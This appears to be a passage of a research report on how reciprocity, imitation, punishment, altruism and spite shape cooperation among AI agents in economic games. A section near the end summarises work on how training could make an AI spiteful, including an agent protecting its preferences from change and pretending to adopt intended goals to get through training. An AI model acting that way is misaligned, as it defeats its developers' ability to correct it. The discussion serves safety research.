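Tit-for-tat is harder to use in a group, because an agent that withholds its contribution hurts everyone. Hintze and Adami (2024) studied what happens when AI agents take some of the places in a public goods game (*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, later published in *npj Complexity*). In the game, a central player and *k* = 4 neighbours each contribute 1 point or nothing, and the pot is multiplied by *r*.

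A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back *r*/5 points, whatever the others do. The player therefore loses points by contributing unless *r* is at least 5. The group gains from each contribution whenever *r* is above 1, so there is a social dilemma for every *r* between 1 and 5.

Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing. Players with higher scores had more offspring, and occasionally an offspring received a new, random probability. The researchers looked for the value of *r* at which players contributed more than half the time after 10,000 generations. They then replaced some of each player's neighbours with agents and compared three policies.

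- **Agents that always cooperate.** These agents added their own contributions to the pot but left the players' threshold where it was. A player surrounded by contributors still gets back only *r*/5 of each point it puts in.
- **Agents that players control.** Each player had a second probability, which determined how often the agents around it contributed. Players came to make their agents contribute, because that cost them nothing, while the threshold for contributing themselves again didn't move. According to Michigan State University's *Study asks*, which announced the work, this policy made the situation worse. In the simulation, though, it did raise the total number of contributions. What it failed to do was give players a reason to add their own.
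- **Agents that mimic the player.** Each agent contributed with the same probability as the player at the centre of its group. This was the only policy that lowered the threshold.

The new threshold is simple to derive. If a share ρ of the *k* neighbours are mimics, a player who contributes brings in ρ*k* further contributions, which those mimics would otherwise have withheld. The pot receives 1 + ρ*k* more points, each of which returns *r*/(*k* + 1) to the player. The player's own cost is still 1 point, so contributing pays if

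*r*(1 + ρ*k*)/(*k* + 1) ≥ 1, or *r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1).

The remaining neighbours make no difference, because their behaviour is the same in both cases. Hintze and Adami's simulations matched the formula, which gives the values in the middle column below.

| Share of neighbours that mimic | *r* needed, central games only | *r* needed if every game counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 4 |
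| Half | 1.67 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 1.25 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The last column allows for a scoring rule that makes mimicry look more effective. Players scored only in games where they were at the centre, and the mimics in those games copied them. Each player also sat in other players' groups, where the mimics copied someone else and a contribution returned only *r*/5. If those games also counted, the threshold would be 1 + *k*(1 − ρ). Mimics would still help, but with a mimic share of one half, the return needed would be 3 instead of 1.67.

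### Late or mistaken copies

The formula also requires mimics to act on a choice the player is making at the same moment. Hintze and Adami built this in by giving the mimics the player's own probability of contributing, and they acknowledge that real agents would observe and copy imperfectly. An agent that has to observe the player's move before copying it can copy only the previous move.

With that delay, the player pays for a contribution now and receives the mimics' contributions in the next round, if there is one. Let *q* be the chance that the same group plays again, and *e* the chance that a mimic does the opposite of what it should. A contribution then adds an average of *q*(1 − 2*e*)ρ*k* contributions from mimics, and the threshold becomes

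*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(1 + *q*(1 − 2*e*)ρ*k*).

If half the neighbours are mimics and there is a 90% chance of another round, the threshold rises only from 1.67 to 1.79. It is 2.5 if the chance of another round is 50%, and back at 5 if the game is played once. If the chance is 90% but the mimics make mistakes 10% of the time, the threshold is 2.05. Mimicry therefore still lowers the threshold in lasting groups despite delay and moderate error, but not among strangers who meet once. Mistakes do less damage here than between two tit-for-tat agents because the player doesn't copy the mimics back, so a mistake doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

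A mimic also has to know whom to copy. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which three people and a bot played ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution, which was multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among them. One type of bot contributed the group's average from the previous round. If a person gave one more token, this bot gave about a third of a token more in total over the following rounds. The person got back 0.375 tokens from their own contribution and 0.125 from the bot's response, so they still lost half a token.

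The bot made little difference, as one would expect with so weak an incentive. Compared with groups whose bot always gave everything, groups with the averaging bot contributed 2.8 tokens out of 100 less per person, and groups with a bot that gave nothing contributed 1.1 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mutzner and colleagues had 236 participants and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects of the bots' strategies. We can learn little from this result about mimics that can respond to one identifiable person.

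A network can even have too many reciprocating agents. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) placed bots at random among simulated individuals who copy their more successful neighbours. These bots cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. If everyone has four neighbours and cooperation gives the partner twice what the cooperator gives up, cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run only if bots fill more than a third of the places. Bots that neither give nor take anything have a similar effect but need to fill two thirds.

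In simulations where cooperating required a smaller sacrifice, cooperation was most common when bots filled about 40–50% of the places. Above that share, bots separated cooperators from one another and left defectors with fewer cooperating neighbours to learn from. Hintze and Adami found no such limit because their players competed with the whole population, not just with neighbours. Part of the decline in the network occurs because, when almost everyone is a bot, the few remaining individuals have nobody to copy, so whether they cooperate depends only on chance.

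### Learning to reciprocate

Tit-for-tat needs to know which of its partner's moves count as cooperation. In a video game such as Cleanup, where agents must leave the apples to clean a river, nobody tells them. Eccles and colleagues tackled this in 2019 by training two types of agent together. "Innovators" learned only from their own material payoffs. "Imitators" also lost reward when they were kinder or less kind than the innovator:

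extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned. In another, the imitator learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. It then judged its own actions by the same standard, which works only if both agents have the same moves and payoffs.

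Groups of one innovator and four imitators earned much more in Cleanup than selfish agents did. When the innovator went to clean the river, several imitators joined it. In Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, the groups learned to pick more slowly. In both games, the innovator had a selfish reason to behave well, because the rest of the group soon copied its bad behaviour.

Two further tests show how much cooperation depended on reciprocity. When Eccles and colleagues rewarded imitators only for choosing the same kinds of action as the innovator, without the niceness term, the group did no better than selfish agents. Such an agent picks up its partner's habits over many games but doesn't respond to what the partner does in the current one. The researchers also took an innovator that had learned to clean, filled the game with copies of it and let them go on learning. Contributions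 soon collapsed, because cooperating had increased the innovator's reward only while it played with imitators.

The imitators were less effective than an older design that switched between two ready-made policies, one cooperative and one selfish. In Coins, a two-player game in which an agent can take coins at its partner's expense, only the older design achieved almost perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a partner learns more easily from abrupt switching than from gradual matching.

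*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a way for an agent to learn both policies during play. The agent can't see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them as what it would earn in the partner's position. It also predicts how the partner will reply to each of its moves. One policy maximises the agent's own reward plus this estimate, as an altruist would. The other maximises its own reward minus the estimate, which has the same form as linear spite. The agent starts with the altruistic policy and keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what it expected. When the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the altruistic one.

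Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma with T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Without switching, the altruistic policy was easy to exploit, earning 0.7 points a round against the learner's 3.7. With switching, the two together earned 5.99 points a round out of a possible 6, whereas two selfish learners together earned 2. Switching worked even when the agent was still learning both policies as it played.

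Switching helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Two selfish learners together scored 14 on average, a selfish learner with a switching agent scored 16, and one with an always-altruistic agent scored 18. The margins of error are large enough that the true order could differ. But the switching agent made about twice as many attempts to stun its partner as the altruistic one, and a stunned partner can't clean the river. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation is less useful when the main problem is dividing up the work. They also restrict the method to two players, where it is always clear who defected.

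Agents may also learn to reciprocate without any special reward for it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work out how to respond from its moves. The learners ended up cooperating with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

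Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three steps. Agents trained against varied strategies learned to adapt to each opponent within a game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it, by making cooperation the other's best reply while keeping more than half of the gains. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Unlike earlier methods such as Advantage Alignment, this one doesn't need built-in assumptions about how a partner learns. But the second step shows that an agent that adapts readily to its partner can be extorted by one that doesn't adapt back.

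### Copying the highest earner

A single act of copying may not show which rule an agent follows. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, point out that a firm that matches a rival's output may be reciprocating or copying a successful firm. Successful reciprocity leads firms towards full cooperation, while copying the most profitable firm leads them away from it.

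In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector always outscores a cooperator it meets, so a player who copies the higher earner copies the defector. Language-model agents can also learn from experience that defectors earn more. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) records the notes that agents wrote for themselves between trials of *OpenCleanup*, a version of Cleanup for five copies of one model. One copy of GPT-6 Luna noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another in the same game had cleared 49 patches of waste and eaten no apples. An agent that copied the higher earner would copy the first, even though the apples depended on cleaning like the second's.

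Copying the highest earner can even lead agents to choose actions that a selfish agent would reject. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend's experiment provides an example. Two firms each decide how many units to produce, and the more they produce in total, the lower the price. The firms make the most money together if each produces 15 units. If each maximises its own profit given the other's output, both produce 20. At 30 units each, the price only just covers the cost of producing another unit. Their profits, with firm A's first, are:

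| | B produces 15 | B produces 20 | B produces 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A produces 15** | 1,946, 1,946 | 1,646, 2,146 | 1,046, 1,946 |
| **A produces 20** | 2,146, 1,646 | 1,746, 1,746 | 946, 1,346 |
| **A produces 30** | 1,946, 1,046 | 1,346, 946 | 146, 146 |

Suppose both firms produce 20 and A tries 30. A's profit falls from 1,746 to 1,346, so a selfish firm would return to 20. But B's profit falls further, to 946, so A is now the more profitable firm. If B copies A, both produce 30 and earn 146. Copying then keeps them there. If B cuts its output to 20, its profit rises to 946, but A's rises to 1,346, so B copies A again and returns to 30.

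The general principle comes from Schaffer's 1988 definition of evolutionary stability for small populations. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) explains that a strategy is stable in this sense if nobody who abandons it earns more than those who keep it. This is the same as maximising the difference between one's own payoff and the average payoff of the others. In a very large population, one agent's choice hardly affects that average, so maximising the difference is nearly the same as maximising one's own payoff. In a small population, an agent can get ahead by lowering its own payoff if it lowers the others' payoffs more. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that firms that copy the most profitable firm, and occasionally experiment, end up at the competitive output, which is 30 in the example.

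Economists call this a spite effect, but the firms need not be spiteful. Each only wants to earn more, but imitation is a poor way to learn how. Customers benefit because they get more goods at a lower price. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including some where nobody benefits, such as those in which agents share a natural resource. For example, the fishing boat that catches the most this season is the most profitable, but if every boat copies it, the fish run out.

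Copying the highest earner can raise the copier's own profit. Ania shows that it always does when sellers of the same product compete on price. In the vending-machine example, a seller that matches its rival's price cut wins back half the customers, though the sellers as a group still lose. Cooperators who mainly meet one another can also survive among agents that copy high earners, as they did on the lattices in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations of guilt.

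People seem to copy success less readily than the theory assumes. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend had 126 participants play for 22 rounds. In the harder versions, participants had one minute to decide, and the screen marked the most profitable choice with a border of asterisks. Even so, output didn't settle at the competitive level, as imitation was supposed to make it do. When the researchers paid only the participant with the higher profit in each pair, in a separate session, every participant produced the competitive amount of 30 units in the last two rounds.

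Other evidence is more favourable to the theory. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) reports experiments in which competitive output predicted behaviour well, even when firms had unequal fixed costs. In theory, the smallest difference in fixed costs should have made this prediction fail. A firm with lower fixed costs can look the most successful whatever it produces, so the others may copy any output it chooses. AI agents that copy one another's strategies would face the same problem if some ran on better models or had richer owners.

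### What copying can't supply

An agent that only copied its partner would never start cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat does start, because it has a separate instruction to cooperate in the first round. Even then, a single tit-for-tat agent among defectors earns 9 points over ten rounds, while defectors paired with each other earn 10 each. If partners meet at random, tit-for-tat agents must make up about 6% of the population before they earn more than defectors. Mimics in a public goods game have no cooperative first move. If the return on contributions is below the players' threshold, the players withhold and the mimics do the same, so the group is worse off than it would be with agents that always contribute.

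A copying agent also has no standard of its own for judging what it copies. Two sellers playing tit-for-tat would sustain a price cartel as reliably as an honest agreement, because each responds only to how the other treats it. Eccles and colleagues' imitators measured niceness only by effects on the imitator. A system trained on human text can pick up collusion as easily as fair dealing. A designer who wants an agent to refuse some kinds of cooperation has to give it a reason that doesn't come from its partner.

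## What do punishment and spite add, and what do they cost?

Copying a defector hurts everyone else in the group, but an agent that can harm the defector alone can make defection unprofitable while still cooperating with the others. The harm destroys resources, though, and an agent that values harming others may harm cooperators too.

### Who would pay to punish?

Suppose that after each round of the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), an agent can fine its partner, giving up 1 point to make the partner lose 3. An agent that defects on a cooperator and is fined keeps 2 points, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. A selfish agent therefore does best to cooperate with a cooperator that is more than two-thirds likely to fine it for defecting. No points are lost if the threat of a fine prevents defection, but each fine that is carried out destroys 4 points, as much as two agents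 together gain by both cooperating for a round instead of both defecting.

Whether the partner believes the threat depends on why the agent would carry it out. A selfish agent gives up the point only if it expects to recover it, which is called instrumental punishment. If a fine would persuade a defector to cooperate, raising the agent's score from 1 point a round to 3, one more round is enough to recover the point. In the last round the agent can't recover it, so a partner that knows this can ignore the threat.

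An envious agent can benefit from fining its partner even without a later reward. The fine lowers its own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 3, which narrows the partner's lead by 2, so the agent's utility rises if its envy weight α exceeds 1/2. It fines only a partner that is ahead, since there is otherwise no lead to narrow. An agent with linear spite loses 1 point and gains 3*s* in utility from its partner's loss, so it imposes the fine if *s* exceeds 1/3, whether its partner cooperated or defected.

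Spite can be general, aimed at a particular group, or vengeful, meaning aimed at those the agent thinks have wronged it or broken a norm (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*). The table shows when each motive leads an agent to pay for the fine, if the motive's weight is high enough and nobody else is watching.

| Motive | Cheated, more rounds to come | Cheated in the last round | Both defected in the last round | Both cooperated |
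|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | If the fine changes later behaviour | No | No | No |
| Envy, α > 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vengefulness towards defectors, *s* > 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear spite, *s* > 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Envy and vengefulness make an agent's threat to punish believable even when the agent has nothing to gain from carrying it out. Linear spite doesn't deter defection here, because the target still does better by defecting on the spiteful agent (2 points) than by cooperating with it (0 points). Vengefulness does deter defection, but if two vengeful agents defect on each other anyway, each gives up 1 point to punish the other and loses 3 from being punished, ending the round with −3 points instead of 1.

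### How people use punishment

People often punish when they have nothing to gain. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite work by Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and others as evidence that the prospect of punishment can sustain contributions to a public good. They also describe two experiments that ruled out instrumental motives. In one, by Falk and colleagues, participants played only once and punishers lost as much as they took from their targets, yet 60% of cooperators punished defectors. Envy can't explain this, because the punishment left the gap between the two players unchanged. If these cooperators had linear preferences, they valued a defector's loss at least as much as an equal gain of their own. In the other, by Fudenberg and Pathak, participants punished low contributors even though nobody learned how much punishment they had received until the experiment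 was over.

Some people also pay to harm those who cooperated, which researchers call antisocial punishment. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* reports a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other, who could then pay to punish. Participants in the United States punished more if their partner had stolen and also if they had ended up with less than their partner, which suggests both revenge and envy. They very rarely punished a partner who hadn't stolen. Antisocial punishment was about ten times as common among participants in India, who punished thieves and non-thieves at similar rates as long as theft didn't leave them poorer than their partner. In the table's terms, their behaviour looks like a mixture of envy and general spite, though they may have had other reasons that the game didn't reveal.

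Antisocial punishment can undo the benefits of punishing defectors. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of it. In a standard public goods game, antisocial sanctions again damaged cooperation. When the lowest contribution determined what everyone received, people punished less, and sanctions raised both contributions and welfare. One possible reason is that a free rider in the second game can't benefit from the others' higher contributions, because its own low contribution reduces what everyone receives.

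Antisocial punishment tends to be more common in countries where cooperation is rare. But *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found that making cooperation more common in a prisoner's dilemma led to more antisocial punishment. The pattern across countries may therefore arise because antisocial punishment reduces cooperation, rather than because low cooperation leads to antisocial punishment.

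Punishment also works less reliably than the best-known experiments suggest. According to the review *Punishment*, defectors sometimes respond to light fines but not to harsh ones, or in early rounds but not in later ones. They are less likely to respond if they see what others earned instead of what others contributed. An analysis of 18 societies found that the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies, but also found signs that journals favour positive results. Most studies that report an overall benefit don't let punished players retaliate. AI agents in an open market could retaliate, so these studies probably overstate what punishment would achieve there.

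Errors make punishment more harmful. *The cost of noise* reports online public goods games in which punishments had uncertain effects. Participants spent more on punishing, but much of the increase was antisocial, and they didn't cooperate more. They lost resources to both fines and lower contributions. Learning agents can have similar problems. Mohamed and colleagues' envious agents, for example, fired at one another in Harvest.

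### Does kindness weaken deterrence?

Two agents can also punish each other without fines, by refusing to cooperate again. Suppose both play the grim trigger, which answers the first defection by defecting forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one, and it can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating is worthwhile if

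δ ≥ (utility of defecting on a cooperator − utility of mutual cooperation) / (utility of defecting on a cooperator − utility of mutual defection).

The table applies this to the running example, for pairs of agents with the same preferences. Guilt here is Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term without their envy term, and the agents compare their payoffs afresh in each round.

| Preference | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Both defect | δ needed |
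|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Altruism, *a* = 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| Guilt, β = 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Spite, *s* = 0.2 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

If we read δ as the chance of another round, selfish agents can sustain cooperation only when encounters last at least two rounds on average. Guilt lowers this minimum to 1.5 rounds because it makes defecting on a cooperator less attractive and changes nothing else. Spite raises it to about 2.6, and at *s* = 1 no encounter is long enough.

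Altruism helps at low weights, but above a weight of 1/4 the agent would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it, so its threat to punish isn't credible. In a game with twice the payoffs of the running example, Alger and Weibull find that altruists with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 can't use this threat to sustain cooperation, however patient they are. Above 2/3 they don't need it. Guilt doesn't cause this problem at any level, because a guilt-prone agent isn't ahead of a defector it punishes and so has no reason to hold back.

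Alger and Weibull leave other threats aside, but two altruists have a better one. Suppose both have a weight of 0.5, and they agree that if one defects, it must cooperate from then on while the victim defects. The victim prefers this, since defecting on a cooperator gives it a utility of 5 instead of 4.5. The offender accepts because it gets 2.5, and would get only 1.5 if it defected too. The first defection therefore raises the offender's utility from 4.5 to 5 for one round and lowers it to 2.5 afterwards. This threat sustains cooperation if δ is at least 0.2, which makes cooperation easier for these altruists than for selfish agents.

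This threat works only if the offender accepts the punishment, and a selfish partner won't. It will defect whatever happens, and the altruist will give in. Kind agents can therefore still cooperate with each other, but they have no credible threat against selfish ones.

#### Kindness when agents can choose how much to give

The economists Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. Alger and Weibull explain that altruists also have less to lose by breaking an agreement, because they still treat each other fairly well after it has broken down.

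In the running example, this doesn't matter below a weight of 1/4, because agents can only cooperate fully or not at all. It matters when they can give a little. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) studies two agents who repeatedly choose how large a gift to send each other. Suppose a gift of size *x* gives the receiver *x* points and takes *x*⁴ from the giver, so small gifts take almost nothing from the giver. If both send the best amount, 0.63, each gains about 0.47 points. Once the agreement fails, selfish agents send nothing, but agents with an altruism weight of 0.05 still send 0.23 and gain about 0.23 points each, almost half of what they gained before. By Nakao's formula, the discount factor needed to keep the agreement therefore rises from 0.25 for selfish agents to about 0.35 for these altruistic ones.

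The result depends on how quickly the giver's loss grows with the size of the gift. If a gift takes *x*² from the giver, equally altruistic agents give only tiny gifts after cooperation breaks down, and the discount factor needed for cooperation falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. Nakao concludes that cooperation can be hardest at moderate levels of altruism, where agents are too kind to punish but not kind enough to cooperate without punishment. Guilt also avoids this problem. When the partner gives nothing, a guilt-prone agent that gives anything falls behind, so giving nothing remains a credible threat.

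#### Kindness when agents can fine each other

Hwang and Bowles found a similar effect when punishment is a fine. In their model, people contribute effort to a public good, see what everyone else contributed, and can then give up some of their own payoff to harm low contributors. Each person has some altruism towards everyone and a reciprocity weight that makes them value high contributors' payoffs more and low contributors' payoffs less. They punish only if their hostility towards a low contributor outweighs their altruism. More altruism therefore lowers the contribution a person must make to escape punishment.

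Suppose each unit of effort in a group of ten returns 0.2 points to every member, and everyone has a reciprocity weight of 0.1. In Hwang and Bowles' equations, raising the altruism weight from 0.02 to 0.06 cuts each person's contribution from 0.4 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's payoff falls from 0.72 to 0.38, even though nobody fines anyone at either level. Contributions rise again as altruism increases beyond 0.06, but they remain slightly below 0.4 even when the weight is close to 1.

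The model depends on people punishing out of hostility. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that if people punished to change behaviour instead, altruists might punish more, because the whole group benefits when a free rider reforms. Altruists might also feel more hostile to a defector if they care about its victims. The evidence that altruism conflicts with punishment is modest. Among American students, those who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment on average. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more punished low contributors less. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2014) found that altruism explained little of the variation in how people played, so its effects on deterrence may be small.

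Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, points out that altruists mind a fine less if the money goes to others. If a defector with an altruism weight of 0.2 must give its victim 3 points, its utility falls by only 2.4. Destroying the 3 points would lower its utility by the full 3, but the points would be wasted. A designer of mildly altruistic agents would usually do better to order compensation and make it slightly larger. Here, 3.75 points of compensation would deter the defector as much as destroying 3.

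### Spite as a bargaining position

Agents that deal with strangers often have to divide something as well as decide whether to cooperate. Suppose two agents have 10 points to split. If they can't agree, they fight, which destroys 4 points and gives each an equal chance of taking the remaining 6. A fight is therefore worth 3 points to each on average. A selfish agent accepts any share of at least 3, so two selfish agents could agree on any split that gives each between 3 and 7.

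If one agent has a spite weight of 0.5, its utility from a fight is 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A share of *x* leaves 10 − *x* for the partner, so the spiteful agent's utility is *x* − 0.5(10 − *x*), which equals 1.5 when *x* is about 4.33. The agent will fight if offered less than that. If the two settle halfway between the lowest and highest shares that both would accept, the spiteful agent gets 5.67 instead of 5. An altruist with a weight of 0.2 would accept as little as 2.

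| Agents | Shares that both would accept, for the first agent | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| First agent spiteful | 4.33 to 7 | 2.67 |
| Both spiteful | 4.33 to 5.67 | 1.33 |

If both agents are spiteful, neither gains an advantage. The halfway split is still 5 points each, as for selfish agents, but they have much less room to disagree about what is fair. At a weight of 1, only an exactly equal split avoids a fight.

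Spite also helps only if the partner knows about it. Suppose a selfish partner makes a single offer to split 10 points, and if the agent refuses, they fight and get 3 points each. If the partner knows the agent is spiteful, it offers 4.33 and keeps 5.67. If it isn't sure, it can risk offering 3 and keep 7 if the agent accepts. The gamble is worthwhile if the partner puts the chance of spite below one third. A spiteful agent that seems selfish will therefore get an offer of 3 and refuse it, and the fight will leave each of them with 3 points.

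### When does selection favour spite?

Visible spite can earn an agent more, so it can spread among agents that copy success or multiply according to their payoffs. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton start from an economic model in which agents act on their preferences and selection favors preferences that earn higher material payoffs. A preference is evolutionarily stable if agents with it can resist a small number of newcomers with any other preference.

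A special case of their game works like the market with two firms in the previous section. Each firm's profit is its output times a price of 10 minus the two firms' total output. Two selfish firms each produce 3.33 and earn 11.1. A firm with a spite weight of 1/3 wants to produce more, since a lower price also hurts its rival. A selfish rival that sees this cuts its own output to 3, and the spiteful firm produces 4. Their profits, with A's first, are:

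| | B selfish | B spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **A selfish** | 11.1, 11.1 | 9, 12 |
| **A spiteful** | 12, 9 | 9.4, 9.4 |

The choice between selfishness and spite is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more by being spiteful, whatever the other firm's preference, but two spiteful firms earn less than two selfish ones. If firms can choose any weight, the stable choice is a spite weight of 1/3. In the same model, altruism is stable when each agent's action helps the other. If each unit of the partner's output raised an agent's price by half a point instead of lowering it by 1, the stable preference would be an altruism weight of 1/3, and two such agents would earn 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for selfish ones.

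The spiteful firm profits only because its rival backs down. If the rival can't see the firm's preferences, or has committed to producing 3.33 whatever happens, the spiteful firm earns 10.8, less than the 11.1 it would earn by being selfish. The committed rival also does better by not reacting, earning 9.3 instead of 9. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that once agents can commit to fixed actions, the other-regarding preference is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a best reply takes even a little effort, selection in a single game favours agents that always play the selfish equilibrium without doing that work.

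DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest why such preferences might survive anyway. An agent that faces many games needs a separate fixed action for each one, whereas a single altruism or spite weight can determine its action in all of them. In simulations with two games, agents evolved such weights when each extra action lowered fitness enough. A small share of strongly competitive games could make the whole population spiteful. When the competitive game had strong negative effects on the partner and the other game had weak positive ones, spite reached about its highest level once the competitive game made up roughly a tenth of play.

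These simulations used populations of only ten agents, and DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that the penalty on extra actions, which was 100 or 200 times the penalty for working out best replies, may look unrealistically large. They suggest that reinforcement learning might produce similar preferences, because it rewards successful behaviour much as selection does and because neural networks seem to favour simple functions. Their agents were not neural networks, so this remains a conjecture about AI. It also assumes that agents can tell what their partners value, which Perrault and Wilder's experiments suggest is difficult.

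Complexity may limit punishment too. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss Boyd and Richerson's argument that agents can enforce almost any behaviour if they also punish those who fail to punish. But such agents need to recognise what counts as cooperation and as punishment in every game, and simpler agents might drive them out if the enforced behaviour is only slightly better than being punished.

### How training could make an AI spiteful

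Macé and colleagues work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. They worry about spite mainly because it could survive when other safety measures fail. An agent has reason to protect its preferences from change, so a spiteful preference might last longer than a bad habit. Spite would make destructive conflict seem less bad to the agent, as in the bargaining example, and might lead it to cause suffering for its own sake. They describe four ways training could produce spite.

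**Spite as a commitment.** If partners give in to agents that seem willing to fight no matter how much they lose, training may reward a real desire to fight. This is more likely in games like Chicken, where each player wants to stand firm only if the other backs down.

If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. The same is true when firms copy the highest earner. With two agents, this selection could produce linear spite with a weight of 1, meaning that an agent values a loss to the other as much as an equal gain to itself. Such an agent would give up some of its own reward to fine cooperators and would reject any bargain that gave it less than an equal split.

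A system trained to imitate people may learn to retaliate out of spite, even when it has nothing to gain, as people did in the experiments above. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people choosing a punishment focus more on whether it fits the offence than on whether it will prevent another.

An agent that learns to punish for good reasons may generalise poorly and become spiteful, punishing far too harshly. Suppose agents in training cooperate because each would defect forever after a single betrayal. Since nobody betrays anyone, the agents never carry out the threat, and training gives them no reason to prefer a milder one. An agent that would retaliate for two rounds earns the same reward as one that would retaliate for a thousand, and the difference appears only after deployment, when somebody makes a mistake.

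Most of the remedies Macé and colleagues propose follow from these causes. Developers could select agents by their own scores rather than their rank, reward them for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove games like Chicken from training, filter vengeful examples out of human data, and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to handle conflict. They could also search for situations that provoke an agent into harmful conflict and penalise spite there, which would address threats that ordinary training never triggers.

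It is hard to penalise spite without also penalising useful punishment. Macé and colleagues want agents that sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and they call for better tests of whether an agent punishes a defector to deter it or just to make it worse off. The experiments on people suggest letting the agent fine another player in the last round, fine one without the target knowing, or fine a cooperator. An agent that punishes only to deter should decline all three chances, provided it believes nobody else will find out.

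The remedies are much less certain to work on an AI that ends up with goals its developers didn't want. If motives that form early in training become lasting goals, developers have to predict both which motives will form and what they will turn into. If early motives don't matter, developers have to hope that an agent trained on less spiteful rewards really adopts them as goals, rather than pretending to so it can get through training. Macé and colleagues say they aren't confident that spite can be reduced in a misaligned AI, but they think some of the measures are easy enough to be worth trying.

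### Would less spiteful agents get worse deals?

One objection to removing spite comes from the bargaining example, in which partners offer 4.33 points to an agent they know is spiteful and 3 to one they know is selfish. Without spite, a well-behaved AI would get its owner 1.33 fewer points in every such deal. Macé and colleagues accept that this could happen but expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know enough about an AI's preferences to respond to them, or may have already committed to a strategy. They also expect the remedies to matter most when alignment has failed, and people have no reason to want a misaligned AI to get better deals. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

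The first part of their reply is convincing where preferences are hidden, because hidden spite leads to fights without improving the offers. But it also weakens their first explanation of how spite arises. If partners don't react to spite during training, training can't reward it as a commitment. Both claims can be true only if agents can read one another's preferences better in training than afterwards. The other three routes to spite don't need this assumption.

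Their point about misaligned AI doesn't help someone whose trading agent works as intended and whose partners can inspect its code or its past deals. That person could get the better offer without spite by giving a selfish agent a public, binding rule to refuse any share below 4.33. Like spite, the rule causes a fight if the partner misjudges it or has an incompatible rule of its own. But the owner can see the limit and lower it when deals start to fail, and the rule gives the agent no reason to harm a partner that has already agreed.

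## Can these dispositions be trained into language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far were short programs or small neural networks that began with no habits. A language model has learned from human writing, and its developers have usually trained it further to be a helpful assistant. It therefore already has dispositions toward its partners before anyone adds a guilt term or a rule for punishing defectors. A designer has to change these existing dispositions, and later training can change them again.

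### How models behave to begin with

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a set of games that economists had earlier given to 112 people. Six of the games were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The table shows how often people and the model cooperated, averaged over these six games.

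| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
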